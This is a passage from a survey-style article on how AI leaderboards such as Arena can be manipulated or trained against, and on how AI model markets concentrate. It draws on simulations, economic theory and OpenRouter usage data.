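A more serious weakness is that the guarantee assumes everyone submits models at the same time. On a live leaderboard, a maker could enter one copy of a model, look at its score, then enter another copy ranked above the first, and repeat this until one scored well by chance. Hays and colleagues leave this problem to future work. A leaderboard could make this harder by fixing the order of existing models and placing any new one below them, but that would penalize companies whose newest model is their best.

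### Helping a model without improving it

Real votes don't fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Some AI models do unusually well against particular rivals or in particular languages. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) shows how someone could exploit this.

One way to raise a model's rank is to add copies of a different model. When every pair of models has the same number of votes, the Bradley-Terry ranking is the same as a ranking by average win rate. Suppose model A wins 52% of its comparisons with ten opponents and model B wins 54%, so B ranks higher. Somebody then adds five copies of model C, which A beats 70% of the time and B beats only 40%. A's average rises to 58% and B's falls to 49%, so A now ranks higher, although neither model has changed.

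Fleisig and colleagues tested how adding copies of one model affects the ranks of others, using a public Arena dataset with 55 models and about 100,000 votes. Adding ten copies of the most helpful model raised others by up to 15 places, though 1 to 7 was more typical. Arena currently lists only "first-party" models, which should stop a company from entering copies of a rival's model, but a company could still enter weaker versions of its own.

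Voters can also help a model by choosing what to ask. Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th when the researchers added comparisons in Hungarian, a language it handled well. The votes in such an attack can all be honest, so a filter for dishonest voting may not catch it. Dishonest votes raised models by up to 20 places, and adding both copies and selected prompts raised one by 45, but only nine of the 55 models rose more than ten places under that combination.

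These attacks used up to 10,000 extra votes, a tenth of the dataset, and the researchers never tried them on the live site. The number of votes an attack needs grows roughly in proportion to the number already on the leaderboard. Moving a model two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes in the dataset, so it might take up to 100,000 on the main text leaderboard, which has more than five million. The smaller coding and search leaderboards are much easier to manipulate.

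First place can depend on very few votes. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) found that reversing three of the 57,477 votes in an older Arena dataset would change the top model, as would adding nine well-chosen votes. An outsider cannot reverse other people's votes, so the three-vote result mainly shows that the leaders were almost tied. Producing a clear lead, with margins of error that no longer overlapped, took 13 times as many changes on average across the datasets tested.

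Fleisig and colleagues suggest giving equal weight to different groups of prompts, so that a large number of Hungarian questions would count for less. They also tested a formula that gives more weight to wins by strong models. With this formula, the largest gain from adding copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain stayed just under three places.

### Training on the test

Other leaderboards use fixed tests, and a maker can raise its score by training its model on the test questions. Outsiders may be unable to detect this if the training data are secret. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tasks a maker would have to train on to reach first place. It assumes that training on a task makes the model the best at that task and leaves its other results unchanged.

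The number of tasks a model must train on to take first place depends on how the leaderboard combines them. It can average the models' raw scores or their win rates, meaning the share of other models that each one beats on a task. Suppose a test has 24 tasks, and the leader averages 70% correct and beats 95% of other models. An ordinary model gets 50% correct and beats half of the others, but on any task it trains on, it scores 100% and beats them all. It must train on ten tasks to pass the leader's average score, but 22 to pass the leader's average win rate, because that win rate is already close to the maximum.

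The results for real benchmarks were similar. The table shows how many tasks the median model would need:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Needed when averaging scores | Needed when averaging win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard, 4,507 models | 24 | 13 | 22 |
| MMLU, 22 models | 57 | 16 | 44.5 |

Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is computationally hard when a leaderboard averages win rates. This offers little protection in practice, because a maker could train on every task instead. Still, averaging win rates forces a cheating maker to train on more of the test, which takes more effort and may make the cheating easier to notice.

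A maker can also prepare for a test legitimately, for example by training on similar questions. Yatong Chen, Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt's *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) models this kind of strategic training, done after a model's main training. As Gordienko and colleagues describe it, the organizer first sets the rules, then the makers decide how much to invest in benchmark-specific gains. The paper examines whether their choices reach an equilibrium and whether the resulting ranking matches the models' underlying ability.

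One remedy it analyzes is "tune-before-test", in which the organizer gives every model the same preparation before scoring it. Suppose model A would score 70 and model B 68 without preparation, and preparation adds 5 points. If only B's maker prepares, B wins 73 to 70. If the organizer prepares both, A wins 75 to 73. Tune-before-test would be easiest with open-weight models, because the makers of closed ones would have to let the organizer train them.

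### Rivals that draw closer together

A common ranking could lead makers to build better models, but also to all build the same one. In Raman and colleagues' model of this competition, makers with similar research strengths tend to end up with similar models. Makers that find different skills easier to improve can keep building different models, even though the leaderboard rewards all of them for the same things.

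In Arena's data, models got closer in overall strength. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's advantage over the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, and over the 50th by 66%. A maker that was 10 points further behind the best rival in a category typically improved by an additional 4.8 points there with its next release. But some differences lasted. For example, Google's and Meta's models were relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations, and relatively weak in coding and mathematics.

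Raman and colleagues do not claim that leaderboards caused this convergence. Makers also learn from one another's published research and hire one another's staff, so they might have converged anyway. Either way, smaller gaps make tricks more rewarding. If the gap between first and tenth place halves, a lucky 10-point gain moves a model up about twice as many places.

### A misleading rank or a worse model

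Luck can raise a copy's rank without changing the model's quality, so a user who trusts the rank may pass over a better model. The harm is small when the two models are close. If the chosen model is really 17 points weaker, voters would prefer its answer 48% of the time and the better model's answer 52% of the time.

The harm can be larger when the ranked model is not the one people get. In April 2025, Arena said that the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on its leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Meta released a different version to the public. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Maverick's second place confused users because they did not find it that good. These complaints are anecdotal, but they are about the model people received. When a maker shows a model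 on Arena before release, the policy now requires written confirmation that the tested and released versions are identical.

A leaderboard makes the models themselves worse only if makers give up real quality to climb it. They might do this if voters prefer long, confident answers. Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It also described the customized Maverick answering a question about the time with bullet points and emojis. Surge sells data to AI companies, so it has an interest in criticizing free votes. Its figure also doesn't measure how much any maker changed a model to win votes.

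The training experiment by Singh and colleagues is more direct, but its result is weak. The model's MMLU score fell by 2.1 points with 30% Arena data and by only 0.6 points with 70%. If Arena data damaged general knowledge, the score should have fallen further with 70%. The much larger gain on Arena-Hard may also reflect answers that people actually find more useful.

Arena has had to correct one of its own measures because it could reward worse behavior. In June 2026, it introduced a leaderboard for agents with a "steerability" score that at first measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. A model that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to earn credit, and a model that made none earned no credit. In September, Arena changed the score to count every turn it could judge. In its changelog, Arena does not mention any maker exploiting the flaw in the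 nearly four months before the change.

Users could also get a worse model because of how a company chooses which candidate to release. According to Singh and colleagues, a company often ends up with several candidates that are good at different things, and a clear lead on Arena can decide which one it releases. To measure any harm, a company could randomly assign users either the candidate that did best on Arena or the one that did best on the company's other tests, then compare how well each group completed its work.

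## Whether the better model wins the users

A model that does well in testing still has to win users from its rivals. People try a model, remember how it did, and go back to it or leave. A benchmark that tests each model once can't show which models people will end up using, so Kim and colleagues added users who remember how models performed to an ordinary accuracy test.

### Ten users and seven models

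Kim and colleagues first scored seven models on the same 500 factual questions. Qwen3 did best, with 60.2 out of 100. The seven scores add up to 208.5, so Qwen3 would have 28.9% of the market if each model's share were proportional to its score.

They then simulated ten users who chose among the models in repeated rounds:

1. Five of the ten users get one question each.
2. Each user picks a model, usually one it already favors but occasionally another.
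3. The user learns whether the answer was correct and adjusts its preference for that model.

Six models competed for the first 100 rounds, and the seventh joined for another 100. In one version the latecomer was Qwen3, and in the other it was DeepSeek V3.2, whose score was about average. The table gives the shares in the second 100 rounds:

| Model | Score | Share implied by score | Share when Qwen3 joined late | Share when DeepSeek joined late |
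|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 60.2 | 28.9% | 36.0% | 57.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.5 | 20.4% | 29.4% | 15.8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 27.7 | 13.3% | 5.6% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.6 | 13.2% | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.2 | 9.2% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.8 | 8.1% | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS | 14.4 | 6.9% | 6.4% | 4.2% |

The best model, Qwen3, came first both times, with more than its implied share. It did much better as an incumbent, partly because users had already had 100 rounds to discover it. A fairer comparison is between its first 100 rounds in each version. Its share was 51.6% when it started alongside five rivals and 36.0% when it joined six established ones. If shares follow scores, the extra rival explains only about four percentage points of that gap.

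DeepSeek did no worse as a latecomer, with 12.0% of choices, than as an incumbent, with 11.6%. Kim and colleagues suggest that a newcomer to a concentrated market struggles to reach its implied share, but DeepSeek fell short by only 1.2 points, or about six of 500 choices.

### Concentration and better answers

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 10,000. Before Qwen3 joined late, the index was

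29.4² + 21.0² + 14.4² + 13.8² + 12.8² + 8.6² = 1,941

and afterward it was

36.0² + 29.4² + 11.6² + 6.6² + 6.4² + 5.6² + 4.4² = 2,430.

In the other version it rose from 3,177 to 3,789. A new competitor usually lowers the index, which is 1,667 for six equal models and 1,429 for seven. Here it rose because users kept moving toward the best model. DeepSeek's arrival probably had little to do with the second increase, but without a version in which no model joined, its effect can't be separated from the effect of users moving.

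In this simulation, users got better answers when the market was more concentrated. The average score, weighted by market share, would be 37.5 if shares were proportional to scores. It was 41.8 in the market Qwen3 joined late and 47.7 in the market it had dominated from the start, and it would have been 60.2 if everyone had used Qwen3. However, the simulation did not let a model raise its price or get worse after winning, which are the usual reasons to worry about a dominant supplier.

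Ten users are too few to estimate how much an early start helps. Each made about 50 of the 500 choices in each half, so one user with a new favorite could move a model's share by ten points. The habits of two or three users could explain the 22-point gap between Qwen3's two results, and Kim and colleagues give no range across repeated runs. The simulation does show that test scores and market shares can diverge, since Llama 3.3 had the third-best score but came sixth in the market Qwen3 joined late.

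The users also had an unrealistic advantage because they learned immediately whether each answer was right. Kim and colleagues propose checking such simulations against real download counts or market shares, and slowing one model down to see whether its users leave.

### When models choose their sources

Kim and colleagues have not yet run an experiment on the other layer of their market, in which models choose among retrievers. For example, a lawyer might ask a general-purpose model about case law, and the model might search the open web instead of a specialized legal database and give a poor answer. The lawyer would then trust the model less for legal questions, and the model would become less likely to use web search for similar ones.

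One bad result therefore affects the choice of both model and database, even if only one supplier was at fault. For example, a legal database could lose traffic because a weak model misread its documents. An evaluator could check for this by pairing the database with several models and measuring how much it improves each model's answers.

A company that owns both a model and a search service could send all the model's search requests to its own service. A better retriever would then never be tested, and users who saw only the finished answers would have no reason to suspect it.

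### Better predictions, fewer people served

Improving every provider's predictions can leave users worse off, even when users can judge quality perfectly. Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues (2023) give an example with three providers in *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition*, retold here with music as the subject.

Of 100 listeners, 60 want jazz and 40 want folk. Three services each recommend one genre and can't tell the listeners apart. Each listener chooses a service that recommends the genre they want, and picks at random if several do or none does.

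If all three services recommend jazz, each gets a third of the 100 listeners. A service that switches to folk gets 40 instead of 33. The other two then share the 60 jazz fans, 30 each, and neither gains by switching too, because it would get only half of the 40 folk fans. Every listener now has a suitable service, although any single service would fail at least 40 of them.

Now all three services get better data, which sorts the listeners into two groups of 50:

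| Group | Want jazz | Want folk | What the services recommend | Listeners left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | Two folk, one jazz | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | All jazz | 10 |

A single service would now fail only 30 listeners, down from 40. But with three services competing, the number left out rises from zero to 10. In the second group, a service that switched to folk would get 10 listeners instead of about 17, so none switches.

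With *m* equally well-known providers and two possible answers, a minority gets served only if it makes up more than 1/*m* of its group. Six services would be enough for the folk fans in the second group, because 20% is more than a sixth. Competition still leaves out fewer listeners here than a single service would, 10 instead of 30. If the data could identify every listener's taste, nobody would be left out.

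Unequal reputations can help listeners with minority tastes. Two equally well-known services would both recommend jazz to a group in which 20% want folk. A service with 10% of the reputation gains little by copying the leader, since most listeners choose the leader when both suit them. Under Jagadeesan and colleagues' formula, an average of about 11% of listeners are then left without a recommendation that suits them, instead of 20%.

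The effect also appeared when simulated providers classified 50,000 photos. With three providers, users got better results when the providers used features from the image-recognition network VGG16 than when they used features from AlexNet, even though a single provider would have made more mistakes with VGG16.

For LLMs, the problem should be smaller whenever a model can ask a follow-up question. A music assistant that asks "jazz or folk?" can serve both groups. The result matters more when the provider can't tell users' needs apart and gives them all the same default answer.

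### Rival drug companies and one doctor

Competition can also correct for suppliers whose interests differ from the user's. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, imagine a doctor choosing among AI systems backed by drug companies. Suppose each company cares about the patient but gains an extra 0.4 when the doctor prescribes its own drug:

| | Drug A | Drug B |
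|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the patient | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Value to company A | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Value to company B | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Average of the two companies | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The average is the patient's benefit plus 0.2 for either drug, so the two biases cancel. Collina and colleagues call this market alignment. It requires some weighted average of the providers' interests, with no negative weights, to match the user's interests up to a constant and an error of at most ε.

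If the doctor tests the systems and then uses the best one, the result in any equilibrium is provably at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned system. With an error ε of 0.05, the result is at most 0.1 worse on a scale from 0 to 1.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the doctor is doing worse than that. Any company could win the doctor over by offering the aligned system. If none does, every company must value the current prescriptions at least as much as the aligned ones, so the weighted average of their values must also be at least as high under the current prescriptions. But that average closely follows the patient's benefit, which is clearly lower now. At least one company must therefore gain by offering the aligned system. In the example, company B would gain from doing so if the doctor were prescribing drug A, because its value would rise from 0.4 to 0.9.

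Competition does not cancel out a bias that all the providers share. Suppose the patient would do best without any drug, at 0.6, but both companies earn an extra 0.2 from any prescription. Company A would then prefer its rival's drug, which gives it 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, to no drug, which gives it 0.6. Neither company has a reason to build a system that recommends no drug. A similar problem would arise if chatbot makers all profited from longer conversations.

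Collina and colleagues tested whether the condition is easier to meet than aligning any single model. They had an LLM judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under 100 differently worded prompts. The best weighted mix of these judges had 52% less squared error, measured against the target judgments, than the best single judge. This supports the idea when models miss the target in different ways, but it provides little evidence about companies with commercial motives.

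### One system for each user or one for everyone

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to many users who want different things. Providers either can tailor a system to each user or must offer everyone the same one. If they can tailor, and a version of market alignment holds for each user separately, competition serves every user nearly as well as an aligned system limited to the information all the providers have.

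The guarantee fails when everyone gets the same system. A provider that wants to keep information from one doctor must keep it from all of them, and the paper constructs an equilibrium in which the systems reveal almost nothing useful. Avoiding this requires a stronger condition, that the interests of some providers are a weighted mix of the users' interests. In a test on opinion surveys, the errors were about 40% larger under the stronger condition. Users of open-weight models and anonymous services therefore have a weaker guarantee than people with personal accounts.

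The two theories differ most in what they assume providers want. The music services want only listeners and get nothing from someone who chooses a rival. The drug companies care about what the doctor prescribes, whichever system the doctor uses. Real AI companies probably want both to attract users and to influence their choices, since they sell subscriptions and some also have products to promote.

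The two theories agree about personalization more than they seem to. A music service that knew each listener's taste would leave nobody out, and problems arise from sorting people only partly. Both theories also assume that users can work out which provider serves them best. Collina and colleagues further assume that users draw the right conclusions from everything a system tells them, and they consider weaker assumptions a priority for future work.

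### What developers buy

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses records from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service Azure to study how businesses and app developers buy access to models. Over about two years, the lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of 1,000. But the average price paid per token stayed fairly stable in 2025 because buyers kept moving to better models.

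In December 2025, most usage on OpenRouter went to models that scored lower than the best one. The top model scored above 0.7 on an index of benchmarks, but about 90% of tokens came from models that scored 0.6 or less. Programmers used models that averaged 0.51 on the index, while people who wanted translations used models that averaged 0.32 and paid far less. No model led in every category of use.

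A low price wasn't enough to win most users either. Open models cost about 87% less than closed models with the same benchmark score, yet their share of tokens rose only from about 25% in January to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the benchmark may miss real differences in quality, or that buyers may value open models less because of concerns about privacy, support or an unfamiliar brand. Some makers may also have inflated their benchmark scores.

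Leaders changed quickly. The ten most popular models in December 2025 had about 60% of the tokens, compared with 30% in September and none in February, when they didn't yet exist. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point that year. This is hard to reconcile with the ten-user simulation, where starting early gave a large advantage. However, new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet took their users mainly from older versions of Sonnet, so a leading model can be replaced while its maker keeps the customers.

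Customers could easily compare models but seldom split their work among them. By mid-2025, about half of the firms on Azure used more than one model in a given month, up from a quarter two years earlier. Most of those firms still sent over 90% of their usage to a single model, which suggests they were trying alternatives rather than choosing the best model for each task.

### Open and closed models as separate markets

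In a student study, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) found little sign that cheap open models forced the makers of closed models to compete between August 2025 and February 2026. Lisk estimates that when one product's price rises by 10%, demand for a typical product of the same type (open or closed) rises by about 1.3%, while demand for a product of the other type rises by less than 0.1%. The first effect is about 15 times the second, with an uncertainty range of 10 to 49.

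Individual models' prices hardly ever changed, so Lisk grouped each maker's models into flagship, balanced and value products and based the estimates on each group's average price. That average can fall just because customers switch to a cheaper model within the group. Lisk also chose the split between open and closed models in advance, so the study can't rule out that another division, such as by task, matters more.

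If the split is real, a market-wide concentration index could understate the power of the leading closed models. Five makers already supplied 87.1% of the tokens in Lisk's data, which puts the HHI above 1,500 even if their shares were equal.

By late 2026, the market was much larger and the leaders had changed again. OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week ending November 22, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), and six of the nine most used models were Chinese. The weekly total a year earlier was 7.18 trillion, according to 刘's *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (2026). One DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash 1017, accounted for 65 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens, or 31%.

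That model had largely replaced its predecessor. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reported that the original V4.1 Flash led in early October with 41 trillion tokens a week. By late November, it had fallen to 15.4 trillion. Usage also swings from week to week. In early December, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* showed the newer model at 77.8 trillion tokens after a drop of 28%.

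Ranking the models by spending gives a quite different order. Anthropic's Claude models had the largest share on most kinds of task. For coding, Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of spending, and DeepSeek's most used model came sixth with 5.2%. Customers send DeepSeek large amounts of low-priced work and pay more to use Claude for work they presumably consider harder or more valuable. 刘 cautions that these figures cover only traffic through OpenRouter and leave out the makers' own services, cloud platforms and consumer apps.

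### Sending requests to sources that delivered

A platform that distributes requests can use past results to decide who gets the next one. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems*, using a simulated market of 100 websites. Each site had an agent that wrote a short profile of what the site offered. The user's agent read the profiles, asked a few sites for documents, and cited the useful documents in its answer. The users' requests came from six months of real search traffic.

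Ten sites could rewrite their profiles after seeing which requests they had received and whether the answers cited them. Over 60 days of traffic, their exposure in the answers rose by 48.6%, while the user's agent got worse at choosing sites. In the rewritten profiles, the sites claimed topics on which they had never supplied a cited document, so the agent kept sending them requests that other sites could have served better.

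The proposed remedy has two parts. Before the agent chooses, "Credit" attaches evidence to a site's profile if an answer to a similar request cited the site and the cited document also bears on the new request. After the agent chooses, "Withhold" removes a site that has changed its profile and has been picked at least twice for similar requests without a single citation. It can give one vacant place to the next candidate that has a past citation. The table shows the results:

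| Version | Quality of site selection, out of 100 | Exposure of the ten sites |
|---|---|---|
| No site rewrites its profile | 51.9 | 5.1 |
| Ten sites rewrite | 50.7 | 7.6 |
| Ten rewrite, Withhold only | 50.9 | 7.1 |
| Ten rewrite, Credit only | 52.1 | 6.4 |
| Ten rewrite, both | 52.8 | 7.3 |

For one question about the history of golf tourism in Spain, the agent had picked Academia.edu because of its rewritten profile. Withhold replaced it with the Guardian, which an earlier answer had cited. The share of profile claims with no delivery to support them also ended 43.8% lower than without the remedy, because sites that delivered got more requests and so had more successes to write about.

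Guo and colleagues combine quality and exposure into a "welfare gain" of 2.01 points. Their formula counts the ten sites' extra exposure as a benefit, one large enough to offset the harm to users when profiles change freely. But the other 90 sites lose the exposure that those ten gain. The quality column is a better guide, and it shows the remedy scoring 0.9 points higher than the market without rewriting. The remedy also improved quality in two more 60-day runs.

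When Guo and colleagues turned the same records into a simple reputation score and reordered the sites by it, quality fell by 2.2 points. A site can be excellent on one topic and useless on another, so the records help only if the platform matches them to the request.

Withhold applies only to sites that have changed their profiles, so a site that registers with false claims and never edits them is exempt, however often it fails. A persuasive false page can also earn citations and then receive credit for them.

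The same 100 sites stayed in the market throughout, so the experiment didn't test how a new site would do. A new site has no citations, so it must win its first requests on its profile alone. A platform could reserve a small share of requests for sites without a record, much as the ten simulated users occasionally tried a model they didn't favor.
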